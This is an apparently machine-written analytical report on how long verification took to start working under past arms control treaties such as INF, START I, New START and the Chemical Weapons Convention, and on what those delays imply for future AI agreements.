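# How long verification took to start working after past arms control agreements, and what that implies for AI agreements

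## The stages between an agreement and working verification

In arms control, verification means gathering information about what the parties to an agreement are doing and judging whether they comply. States have applied it to limits on nuclear missiles, nuclear tests, chemical weapons and conventional armies. It is seldom fully working when they reach an agreement.

The *verification lag* is the time from a stated starting event, such as the political agreement or the signature, to a stated level of working verification. *Working verification* means monitoring or inspection that can detect at least some of the violations the agreement exists to prevent. If two rivals agree to cap a weapon they both own, and satellites can count it from orbit, each may be able to check the other the next day. If the weapon sits inside buildings, the two governments must first settle who may enter and what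 they may look at, then find and train inspectors, and perhaps wait for their legislatures to vote. If nobody yet knows how to tell a permitted item from a forbidden one, somebody must also invent a method.

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that parties to an artificial intelligence (AI) treaty would have to catch defectors quickly and reliably. The paper uses evidence from nuclear arms control because most attempts at ambitious verification have been made there. How long nuclear verification systems took to start, as distinct from how well they worked, matters most for an agreement that governments reach in a hurry during a crisis.

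Much of the evidence comes from five regimes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies *safeguards*, which check that states without nuclear weapons are not turning civil nuclear material into bombs. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to admit each other's inspectors. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550; it has since expired, and nothing has replaced it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and opens stockpiles and chemical plants to international inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion. It has never entered into force, but much of its verification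 system already operates (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

### What a party risks while it waits

A party that starts complying before it can check its rival is vulnerable, because it has given something up without knowing whether the other side has too.

Official standards for verification have long required timely detection. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), American officials in the 1970s judged a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration preferred "effective" verification and wanted to catch lesser violations too, because a rival who cheats freely does political damage even without gaining a military advantage. Woolf adds that the two standards sounded similar when officials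 defended treaties before the Senate. Under either standard, late detection is of little use. If a violation takes ten months to complete and the first inspectors arrive in month twelve, they can report it, but their government can no longer prevent it.

Baker argues that weak verification deters cheating less, makes it less likely that anyone will stop a cheater, and gives each side a reason to cheat first in case the other is about to. The argument assumes that both sides can see the verification is weak. It also assumes that they face either a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, or a low-trust assurance game, where each would rather comply, but only if the other does.

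In the assurance game, whether a side complies depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to comply. In an example with invented numbers, each side values mutual compliance at 3, cheating on a compliant rival at 2, mutual cheating at 1, and complying alone at 0. A side that thinks its rival will comply with probability *p* expects 3*p* from complying and 1 + *p* from cheating, so it complies only if *p* is above one half. If complying alone is more dangerous, worth −2 instead of 0, the expected value of complying is 5*p* − 2, and *p* must exceed three quarters. Inspections can provide that confidence once they are working, but until then it must come from somewhere else.

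The exposure is not always large. Woolf cites Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, who told the Senate in 2002 that the Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. The treaty's limit also applied only from 31 December 2012, its final day, so neither side could violate it earlier. Where cuts come in yearly steps, a party that complies alone in the first year has given up only that year's cut. A verification system can also have some effect before it is complete. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that even low levels of verification deter cheating, because a potential cheat cannot be sure of going unnoticed.

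Delay hurts honest parties in another way, though, because until verification starts, a falsely accused state has no accepted way to demonstrate its compliance.

### From political agreement to full operation

Most formal agreements pass through roughly the same stages. The right-hand column of the table gives dates for a hypothetical treaty between two rivals. The treaty limits how many missiles of one type each side can have, and each side keeps those missiles at 40 declared sites. The rivals also agree to build a network of sensors to detect launches from anywhere else.

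| Stage | What happens | Month in the invented treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political agreement | Leaders or negotiators commit themselves in public to the main terms | 0 |
| Signature | Their representatives sign the finished text | 3 |
| Ratification | Each state gives its formal consent to be bound | 9 |
| Entry into force | The treaty becomes legally binding on its parties | 10 |
| First declaration | Each party reports the items, sites or activities that the treaty covers | 11 |
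| First inspection or sensor data | Inspectors visit a site, or a treaty sensor sends its first readings | 12 |
| Completed baseline | Inspectors have checked the first declarations against what is on the ground | 17 |
| Full operation | All the verification that the treaty provides for is in place | 96 |

The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signing a treaty does not bind a state if the treaty is subject to ratification. Signing does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Some treaties enter into force on signature, while others do so only after all the signatories, or a set number of them, have ratified.

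The order can change. For New START, the two sides exchanged lists of the sites open to inspection, with diagrams, the month after signature and well before either legislature had approved the text, according to the timetable in Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security New START*. States can also carry out some or all of a treaty's terms before it enters into force, which is called *provisional application*, or hold trial inspections while they are still negotiating. For a large multilateral treaty, they usually set up a *preparatory commission*, a temporary body that builds the treaty's organisation in the years before entry into force.

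UNIDIR also observes that negotiators who run short of time sometimes leave the details of verification to the preparatory phase or to implementation. This makes agreement easier but may put the treaty's implementation at risk. Negotiators seem likely to defer these details if they reach an agreement during a crisis.

### The tools of verification

A *declaration* is a party's own report of the number, type and location of the items an agreement covers. It proves nothing alone, but it gives inspectors a claim to test. UNIDIR gives the example of a treaty that cuts an army of 35,000 by ten per cent a year. After one year the count should be 31,500, and an error in the original 35,000 would carry into every later count. A *baseline inspection* is an early visit to catch such errors by checking the first declaration against what is on the ground. Some treaties skip this step, and the parties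 accept each other's opening figures.

*On-site inspection* sends people to a site for a limited time. Routine visits follow a schedule, short-notice visits leave less time to hide anything, and challenge inspections follow an allegation of cheating. Each needs rules about notice, equipment, routes and access, and the inspected state can usually reject individual inspectors. It may also be able to cover equipment or close off rooms that have no bearing on the treaty, which negotiators call *managed access*. UNIDIR notes that challenge inspections, which should be the fastest kind, often are not, because a treaty body may have to approve the request and the accused state can stall at many points. Inspectors can also stay at a site continuously, as they did under the INF Treaty, when they watched the exit of a missile plant around the clock.

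*Remote sensors* collect data without a visit. The test ban's stations detect seismic waves in rock, pressure waves in the sea, and low-frequency sound and radioactive particles in the air. Cameras and seals provide similar monitoring inside nuclear plants. Sensors run continuously, but somebody has to build them, choose where to put them and keep the host from tampering with them.

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which it uses without the other party's help. The term is deliberately vague. UNIDIR calls it a euphemism for every source of information a state has, including its intelligence services. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out during the Cold War that negotiators defined obscure items of missile hardware in meticulous detail but left this term open, and neither side pressed for a definition. Most important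 for timing, Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, whereas on-site inspections exist only under one. Collection on anything visible to satellites is therefore already under way when negotiations start.

A treaty still helps here, because Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. As New START neared its end, The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* noted that the formal prohibitions on interference would lapse with the treaty. Once the sensors have collected data, analysts compare and interpret it, and political leaders then decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation. Woolf describes this process as more political than technical.

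### Starting and stopping the clock

How long verification took in the invented treaty depends on where one starts and stops counting, so several answers are correct. An official could say two months, counting from entry into force to the first inspection. A critic could say one year, counting from the political agreement to the same inspection. Counting from the political agreement to the last sensor station gives eight years. If satellites could already count the missiles at the declared sites, one could even defend an answer of zero for that part of the deal.

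A figure for verification lag means little unless its start and end events are specified. To measure how long the parties are exposed without working verification, the count should start at the political agreement if that has a clear date, and otherwise at signature, because that is when the parties begin to expect restraint of each other. Entry into force is the right starting point for measuring only how fast an inspectorate performs once it has legal authority. Counting from there leaves out ratification, which in some cases is most of the wait.

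Choosing where the count ends takes more care, because inspections may start later than the right to inspect, and the first one may detect very little. Under New START, the right began 60 days after entry into force, according to Defence IQ, and a party might use it that week or later. If one of the 40 sites in the invented treaty holds undeclared missiles, inspectors who visit one site at random have a 2.5 per cent chance of choosing it. After visits to 20 different sites the chance is 50 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent only when the baseline is complete, and that generously assumes that inspectors recognise what they see and that nobody moves the missiles between visits. Inspectors would still miss any missiles at a secret 41st site.

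A verification regime may be fully operational and still fail to detect the violation that matters. The IAEA's older safeguards focused on the nuclear facilities that states declared, and by Baker's account they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, most seriously in Iraq.

The endpoint should also not depend on one verification method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim nuclear agreement, possibly an informal political arrangement, in which each side would expose its missiles for the other's satellites to count, with no visits. If the endpoint were the first inspection, such a deal would never reach it, even though the parties might have working verification within weeks.

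For multilateral regimes, the time until verification works has to be measured separately for each state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges each member without nuclear weapons to conclude its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so the treaty can be in force for years while a particular member remains unchecked. Where a regime is still incomplete, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

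### A small and uneven sample

Baker counts just over a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, spread across more than fifty years. In the rest of post-war arms control he finds two major ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which its parties have since abandoned. An average would mean very little if the sample also included inspections imposed by the UN Security Council, as in Iraq, or the dozens of missions listed by UNIDIR that have monitored ceasefires and troop withdrawals since the 1950s. Imposed inspections are not agreed between equals, and observing a troop withdrawal is easier than ruling out a hidden weapons plant.

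The cases are also not independent. The INF Treaty's inspections gave negotiators a model for the 1991 strategic arms treaty, START I. The teams that negotiated New START included former START I inspectors and could draw on fifteen years of practice under that treaty. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems succeeded weaker ones. A short lag in a later treaty may therefore reflect *standing capacity*, meaning inspectors, equipment, procedures and legal powers that existed before they were needed for that agreement. The lag excludes the years spent building that capacity and any preparatory science. For example, an international group of experts was helping to devise the test ban's monitoring before formal negotiations on the treaty began.

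Some verification regimes are still incomplete. On-site inspections under the CTBT cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so the total lag for that part of its verification is not yet known.

The most serious gap in this evidence is that it leaves out failures. There is no list of agreements that governments dropped because they could not see how to verify them, and such talks tend to leave few events that can be dated. The closest example is the ban on all nuclear tests that Washington and Moscow discussed in the early 1960s. They could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, and partly for that reason the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. Verification concerns have also led to broader bans. The INF Treaty eliminated all the missiles it covered, partly because zero is easier to verify than a small permitted number. In the treaties that were concluded, then, negotiators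 had already fitted the terms to what they could check, so the delays were probably shorter than they would be for a subject that is harder to verify.

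## Waiting for ratification under START I and New START

New START shows how long ratification can delay inspections even when the parties are otherwise nearly ready to start. When the United States and Russia signed it, they had already spent fifteen years inspecting each other's strategic missiles and bombers under START I, and they could reuse the inspectors, procedures and communication links. The first American inspectors still didn't arrive in Russia until 370 days after the signing, and for the first 303 of those days the treaty was not yet in force.

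| Event | Date | Days from signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidents sign the Joint Understanding | 6 July 2009 | −276 |
| START I expires and inspections stop | 5 December 2009 | −124 |
| Signature of New START | 8 April 2010 | 0 |
| US Senate consents | 22 December 2010 | 258 |
| Russian parliament completes its approval | 26 January 2011 | 293 |
| Entry into force | 5 February 2011 | 303 |
| Deadline for exchanging databases | 22 March 2011 | 348 |
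| Right to inspect begins | 6 April 2011 | 363 |
| First US inspection team arrives in Russia | 13 April 2011 | 370 |

### The gap after START I

Both governments knew years ahead that START I would expire in December 2009, and both wanted to keep some of its monitoring. According to Woolf, they had no replacement ready because they disagreed about what form it should take. Russia wanted another full treaty with detailed definitions and counting rules. The George W. Bush administration instead proposed a modified version of the Moscow Treaty, with an annex that would carry over some of START I's monitoring. The two sides agreed to negotiate a formal treaty only in April 2009, after Barack Obama took office, which left them eight months before START I expired.

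On 6 July 2009 Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, then the Russian president, signed a Joint Understanding in Moscow. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary written for the Senate, it provided for one limit on missiles and bombers and another on their warheads, with simpler and cheaper verification than under START I. This was the closest thing New START had to a political agreement, but it was a loose one. The negotiators later added a third limit that also covered empty launchers, which either side could otherwise have kept for a rapid build-up. The first inspection came 646 days after the Joint Understanding: 276 to finish and sign the treaty, 303 to bring it into force and 67 to get inspectors to Russia.

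The right to inspect lapsed with START I, four months before the new treaty was ready to sign. Edward Warner, the US Defense Secretary's representative at the talks, said that no inspections had taken place in either country since START I expired (Pellerin, 2011, *New START Treaty to Take Effect Feb. 5*). The gap had lasted 494 days when the American team landed. The two countries had also stopped exchanging full data on their forces. The last exchange was in July 2009, according to Collina's *New START in Force; Missile Defense Looms*, so by March 2011 the figures were 20 months old.

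The gap was probably less dangerous than its length suggests. Satellites still monitored missile fields and submarine bases, and Woolf points out that the data from START I would stay useful as long as the two sides kept the same weapons in service. The data were less useful for new weapons. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) records that American officials first had a chance to see Russia's RS-24, a mobile missile with several warheads, in March 2011.

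The treaty's timetable also limited the risk. New START gave the parties until 5 February 2018, seven years after entry into force, to meet its limits. Neither side could break those limits in 2010, so each lost only information about the other's forces during the wait. If the limits had applied from signature, each government would have had to observe them for a year while judging its rival's compliance from satellites and intelligence alone.

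### Two votes in 303 days

The Senate accounted for most of the wait. It voted 258 days after the treaty was signed, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) counts more than 20 hearings before the vote. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty on 16 September 2010, but the full Senate did not debate it until mid-December. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The vote was 71 to 26, so the treaty would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted against it. Brookings (2011) called the debate surprisingly difficult.

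Verification was one of the main subjects of dispute. Woolf reports that some critics doubted the monitoring would be enough to catch Russian violations, while others feared that Russia would learn too much about American forces from it. Intrusive inspection can therefore slow ratification as well as help justify it. But it can't fully explain the delays, because the Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions and still took about a year from signature in May 2002 to entry into force in June 2003.

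Legislatures also use ratification to press for other things. Collina writes that the Senate would let the treaty enter into force only if the president pledged to seek talks with Russia, within a year, on shorter-range nuclear weapons. Obama certified this and five other points on 2 February 2011. The Russian parliament had approved the treaty on 25 and 26 January, and its own resolution stated that Russia could withdraw if the United States or its allies built missile defences that significantly weakened the Russian deterrent. Foreign ministers Hillary Clinton and Sergey Lavrov exchanged the ratification documents in Munich on 5 February.

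Before the treaty entered into force, the two governments exchanged site lists and diagrams and agreed to apply its definitions provisionally. These steps let each side plan visits and settle what the treaty's terms referred to, but neither side had the right to inspect a base until the treaty took effect.

### From entry into force to the first inspection

Once the treaty was binding, the remaining steps followed a fixed timetable, which Defence IQ sets out. The parties had 5 days to tell each other which types of aircraft would carry their inspectors and 25 days to exchange the names of inspectors and aircrew. Databases were due by day 45. By day 60 each side had to hold an *exhibition* for any type of weapon it had not displayed under START I, showing the weapon's technical features to the other side's experts.

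In March Russia exhibited the RS-24, and the US Air Force showed a Russian team that its B-1B bomber could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Brookings reports that each side also handed over about 100 pages of data in late March, listing the location and unique identifier of every missile, launcher and bomber. Inspectors at a base could then compare the identifier on a weapon with the one in the database.

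The first American team arrived on 13 April, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). That was one week after the right to inspect began, which suggests that the inspectors were ready. The negotiators had chosen the 60-day wait before that right began, so its length does not show how fast an experienced inspectorate could have started if its government had wanted to hurry.

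The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. Both countries used their full quota in 2011, in less than nine months. On each visit to a base with deployed missiles, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile, so they could check at most ten missiles a year, out of a force of up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Short notice partly made up for this small sample.

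Other parts of the system started later. The parties had 180 days to demonstrate their equipment for playing back *telemetry*, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, and they could not begin exchanging recordings until 2012. The United States had three years to exhibit launchers that it had already converted to other uses. The system was not fully operating until well after the first inspection, although the parties did not need all of these measures to begin checking the declared forces.

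### What New START inherited

Rivals with no earlier treaty could not expect to hold their first inspection within 67 days of entry into force, as the New START parties did. Both New START negotiating teams included former START I inspectors, who knew from experience which procedures had worked at a missile base and which had caused arguments, and could write the new rules accordingly. The provisions on national technical means are almost identical in the two treaties.

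The two governments also already had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock to exchange official messages about their forces, so notifications could start on the first day. By May 2012, the State Department had counted more than 2,300 notifications, covering events such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours.

Knowledge of the other side's arsenal also carried over from START I to New START. When the two countries negotiated START I, American officials did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, and they worried about a hidden reserve. Woolf notes that by 2010 the United States had been counting those missiles for fifteen years and was much less concerned, so the negotiators could drop some costly measures. For example, NTI's *New START Treaty* points out that the new treaty had no permanent monitors at the gates of missile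 factories. New START also dropped the separate round of baseline inspections that START I had required.

The negotiators did have to agree on some new procedures. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I had assigned a standard number to each missile type. Inspectors therefore needed to look at the front end of a missile without learning the design of its warheads, so the treaty let the host cover each warhead. It also let inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. The negotiators did this work before the treaty was signed, so it doesn't add to a delay measured from signature.

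### START I's longer wait

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved less than five months later, leaving strategic nuclear weapons in four successor states. The US Senate and the Russian parliament approved the treaty in the autumn of 1992, but Russia would not complete ratification until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to join, on 5 December 1994, and START I entered into force that day, 1,223 days after it was signed.

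The rules of the commission that handled disputes under START I had assumed two parties, so they had to change when the treaty's membership did. Amendments published by the U.S. State Department provided for representatives of five countries to take turns as chair. Under the treaty's Inspection Protocol, also published by the State Department, the deadlines for the lists of inspectors did not start running until the treaty entered into force.

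START I inspections began in March 1995, about 43 months after signature but only three months after entry into force. Measured from entry into force, START I was nearly as fast as New START. Almost all of the difference in total time came from the period before the treaties became binding, which lasted four times as long for START I. The design of its inspections did not cause that delay, and nobody could have predicted it from the text in July 1991. When an agreement depends on several governments completing legal steps, events in any of those countries can delay it.

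### Applying a treaty before it is in force

When ratification is slow, the usual legal remedy is to apply the treaty provisionally, which can include inspections if the signatories wish. Governments are often reluctant to allow inspections this early. Legislatures expect to give their approval before a rival's inspectors are admitted to military bases, and the inspectors may need immunities that only domestic law can give them. A government may also hesitate to reveal its forces under a treaty that either side's legislature could still reject.

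The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, applied it provisionally in two stages. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. A protocol signed at the same time put some provisions into effect immediately, including those for a consultative body to settle disputes, but not those for inspections. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors had to divide its share of the permitted weapons among themselves, which they did in May 1992. On 17 July 1992 the parties began to apply the whole treaty provisionally, and baseline inspections started. The treaty formally entered into force on 9 November.

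Provisional application therefore brought inspections forward by a little under four months, after a wait of 20 months. It helped once the parties agreed on what they were implementing and only legal formalities such as the last ratifications remained, but it could not help with the earlier dispute over who owned which tanks. New START's text was finished and its inspectors were experienced, so full provisional application might have removed most of the 303-day wait. But it would have opened American missile bases to Russian inspectors before the Senate had voted.

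The Open Skies Treaty took almost ten years to enter into force, for purely legal reasons. It allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. States signed it on 24 March 1992, but it needed ratification by every signatory that had to accept a large number of flights. Russia and Belarus did not ratify until 2001, and the treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002. The aircraft and cameras were available long before that, and many signatories flew trial missions by mutual consent during the 1990s. Those missions gave crews practice, but a host could refuse one without breaking the treaty. The test ban treaty has an even more demanding rule for entry into force and is still not in force.

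Extending a treaty can be much quicker than replacing it. New START allowed the two governments to extend it once, by up to five years. On 21 January 2021 Joe Biden announced that the United States would seek the full five years, and NTI's chronology shows the extension in place by 4 February, one day before the treaty would have expired. The two governments needed only two weeks because they had agreed on the option in 2010 and the Senate had approved it with the rest of the treaty.

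### How the inspections stopped

Inspections had already stopped by the time of that extension. The Covid-19 pandemic halted them in 2020, and they never resumed, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). In August 2022 Russia formally barred inspections, arguing that American travel restrictions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine prevented Russian inspectors from working in the United States. The two sides planned to meet in Cairo that November to discuss resuming inspections, but Russia postponed the talks the day before they were due to begin.

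On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Russian defence ministry said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits and continue to give notice of missile test launches. In June the United States responded by withholding its data updates, telemetry and notifications about the status and location of its forces. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, some observers called what remained a "zombie" treaty. Inspectors had worked for roughly nine of the fifteen years that the treaty was in force.

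New START expired on 5 February 2026. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, cites a report from that day that negotiators had discussed continuing to observe the limits, although neither president had agreed. The report did not cover whether verification would continue. Donald Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the limits and that the United States had declined because it wanted a better agreement that would include China (*How America's "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026).

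Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three might one day accept a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but warns that the cap could become unstable without formal verification.

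The American and Russian risk reduction centres still operate, so a new agreement could use them for notifications from the start. Inspection experience is harder to preserve. New START's inspections began 16 months after START I's stopped, whereas a successor signed at the end of 2026 would come after more than six years without any. Some of the people who knew how to run inspections will have retired or moved to other work, and China has never taken part in inspections of this kind. The next treaty may therefore need longer than New START's 67 days between entry into force and the first inspection, even if it is ratified quickly.

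## Recruiting inspectors and checking the first declarations

When New START entered into force, the United States and Russia could call on people who had inspected each other before, but governments that sign the first treaty of a new kind have no experienced inspectors. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) both started without them. The first inspectors arrived 206 days after signature under the INF Treaty and 1,600 days after signature under the CWC, and recruiting and training explain very little of the difference.

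A government or treaty body first creates an inspection office with a budget and the legal authority to inspect. The office then finds people who know the weapon and, ideally, the language, and trains them. Meanwhile, the parties have to agree on which instruments inspectors may carry, what they may open, measure or photograph at a site, and which airports they must arrive at, which treaties call *points of entry*. Inspectors also need visas, and their aircraft need clearance to land. Only then can the baseline inspections start. A government can hire and train inspectors on its own, but it needs the other side's agreement on equipment and flights.

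### A new agency in five months

On 1 December 1987, a week before the United States signed the INF Treaty, a group of ten under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel began planning who would inspect Soviet missile sites and how. The official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), records that they had no money, staff or organisation, only the outline of inspections in the treaty text. They also had little experience to draw on. The Stockholm Document of 1986 allowed its 35 signatory states to send small teams of officers to observe one another's large military exercises, and the United States had made one such inspection in 1987.

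Daniel's group first had to recommend which part of the government should run the inspections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a larger role, but it had 188 people and a budget of $29 million. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people and $293 billion, so it could supply staff and aircraft within about 90 days. On 15 January 1988 Ronald Reagan told the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA). The agency got its charter on 26 January and its director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, on 1 February. A week later its first staff, about 40 people, moved into temporary offices at the Coast Guard's headquarters. Early estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

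Lajoie had little time to train anybody. Some experts expected the treaty to enter into force by 1 April, in which case inspections could have begun on 1 May. He chose team leaders whose judgement he trusted and let them decide on the spot, since a team inside the Soviet Union would be out of direct contact with Washington. Most of the first 20 had at least 15 years' service, spoke Russian and had commanded small units. They helped pick the others, and by mid-March, about six weeks after Lajoie started, OSIA had identified 200 inspectors.

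Most of these people already knew the subject. The armed forces employed Russian linguists, former attachés in Moscow and officers who had run American missile units, so OSIA mainly had to persuade the services to release them. An agency hiring from outside government would probably have needed far longer to find 200 such people. Even OSIA ran short of support and logistics staff, and its people commonly worked 60 to 70 hours a week that spring.

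Much of the remaining work needed Soviet agreement. The negotiators had left practical matters such as visas, flight call signs and message formats out of the treaty, and the two sides settled more than a hundred of these points at meetings in Moscow, Washington and Vienna between March and May. They standardised the measuring and photographic equipment, and agreed that an inspector could carry a notebook, a torch and a compass. More serious disagreements about what the treaty meant went to the foreign ministers. The Senate delayed its final debate until the two governments had exchanged notes on nine of these disagreements on 12 May.

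Transport was also a problem. The treaty specified eleven points of entry, and once a Soviet team had named the site it wanted to see, its American escorts had nine hours to get it there. Scheduled commercial flights in Europe couldn't meet that deadline, and leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year. The US Air Force did not agree to fly the teams until early April.

OSIA's rehearsals began on 7 April. Its staff played Soviet inspectors at the 31 American sites in the United States and western Europe, speaking Russian and working from the real site diagrams. Two of Lajoie's colonels had recommended a delay, partly because several team leaders weren't available, but he refused. Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, said afterwards that it had been in the American interest to make mistakes before the real inspections started. The Soviet Union also rehearsed at its own sites.

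The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents on 1 June, two months later than first forecast. The delay helped OSIA, which would have held only 14 of its 22 scheduled exercises if inspections had started on 1 May. Because preparation went on during ratification, nearly all of the 176 days between signature and entry into force were spent preparing.

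### Checking 161 sites in 60 days

The treaty allowed 60 days for baseline inspections, beginning 30 days after entry into force. The inspectors would check declarations the two governments had already made in a memorandum attached to the treaty. It listed the missiles, launchers and sites the treaty covered, with dimensions and coordinates. The governments exchanged corrections on 21 May and an update on 1 June. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles at 130 sites in the update, and the United States declared 846 missiles at 31 sites.

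A team of ten had 24 hours to confirm the numbers at a site. The team could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold one of the listed items, so the dimensions in the memorandum also determined where inspectors could search.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites between 1 July and 29 August, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections. A separate chronology from the Federation lists 133 American inspections, perhaps because it counts visits to neighbouring sites differently. If the lower figure is right, each of the 20 original teams averaged about six inspections in two months.

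By 29 August, 265 days after signature, each country had checked the other's declared force. Neither had been at risk for long, because both kept their missiles until inspectors could watch them being destroyed. The Soviet Union destroyed its first SS-20, the three-warhead missile that had most worried NATO, on 22 July. The United States destroyed its first missiles on 8 September.

The remaining Soviet site, the missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, needed permanent monitoring. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a longer range. The two were similar enough that an SS-20 might leave the plant disguised as an SS-25. Up to 30 Americans could therefore live beside the plant and watch its gates day and night, though they couldn't go inside. The Soviet Union got the same right at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors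 for the American Pershing II missile. Both countries had monitors in place within the first week of July.

The monitors' equipment took much longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that during their first weeks there, the American commanders were still discussing construction schedules and technical data on the monitoring equipment with Soviet officials. The Americans moved into permanent housing in April 1989. CargoScan, a system for X-raying large shipments, did not begin working until 21 March 1990, 834 days after signature and almost 21 months after monitoring started. Until then the team could watch the traffic and measure what came out, but without its best tool for checking a missile inside a closed canister. Inspectors could fly in with their instruments as soon as the treaty allowed, but an X-ray building needed a construction site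 and the host's cooperation.

OSIA soon became a permanent inspection agency. In the treaty's first year, American teams made 244 inspections and watched 945 missiles being destroyed. The agency then took on START I and other treaties. It expanded to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

### Four years to reach 65 ratifications

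Two countries can send their own officials to inspect each other, but a treaty open to every state usually needs a more neutral body. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution in nearly half of cases. The CWC created a new institution, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague.

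The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993. It would enter into force 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, but no sooner than two years after opening. The two-year minimum left time for a preparatory commission to build the organisation, and the 180 days gave everyone notice of the starting date. If 65 states had ratified by mid-July 1994, the convention would have entered into force in January 1995, but the 65th, Hungary, did not ratify until 31 October 1996.

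| Stage | INF Treaty | Days from signature | CWC | Days from signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | 8 December 1987 | 0 | 13 January 1993 | 0 |
| Last ratification needed | 1 June 1988 | 176 | 31 October 1996 | 1,387 |
| Entry into force | 1 June 1988 | 176 | 29 April 1997 | 1,567 |
| First inspection | 1 July 1988 | 206 | 1 June 1997 | 1,600 |
| Baseline complete | 29 August 1988, all declared sites | 265 | 11 November 1997, declared weapons stores | 1,763 |

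The first inspections began 30 days after the INF Treaty entered into force and 33 days after the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Most of the wait for chemical weapons inspections came earlier, while governments were ratifying the convention.

The Preparatory Commission used the time to write the new organisation's rules. At their first conference, in May 1997, the member states approved more than 70 decisions in about three weeks. The commission had already made most of these decisions, according to *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* (Leklem, 1997). The decisions included guidelines for routine and challenge inspections, and a 1997 budget of nearly $45 million, two thirds of it for verification.

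The commission also trained the first inspectors. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 135 people completed a 20-week course that finished with trial inspections in China, Germany, Japan and four other countries. The OPCW hired 111 of them when the convention entered into force. The other 24 came from countries that had not yet ratified, so the inspectorate started without almost a fifth of the people trained for it. Fourteen of them joined later in the year. According to an OPCW summary, the first budget had assumed 140 inspectors from this group.

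### Late declarations and missing instruments

The convention's members had 30 days from entry into force to declare their chemical weapons, related facilities, and certain chemical plants. Only 31 of the 87 states that owed a declaration met the deadline, even though the convention had opened for signature more than four years earlier. By the end of 1997 the OPCW had received declarations from 73 of its 105 members, and many were incomplete.

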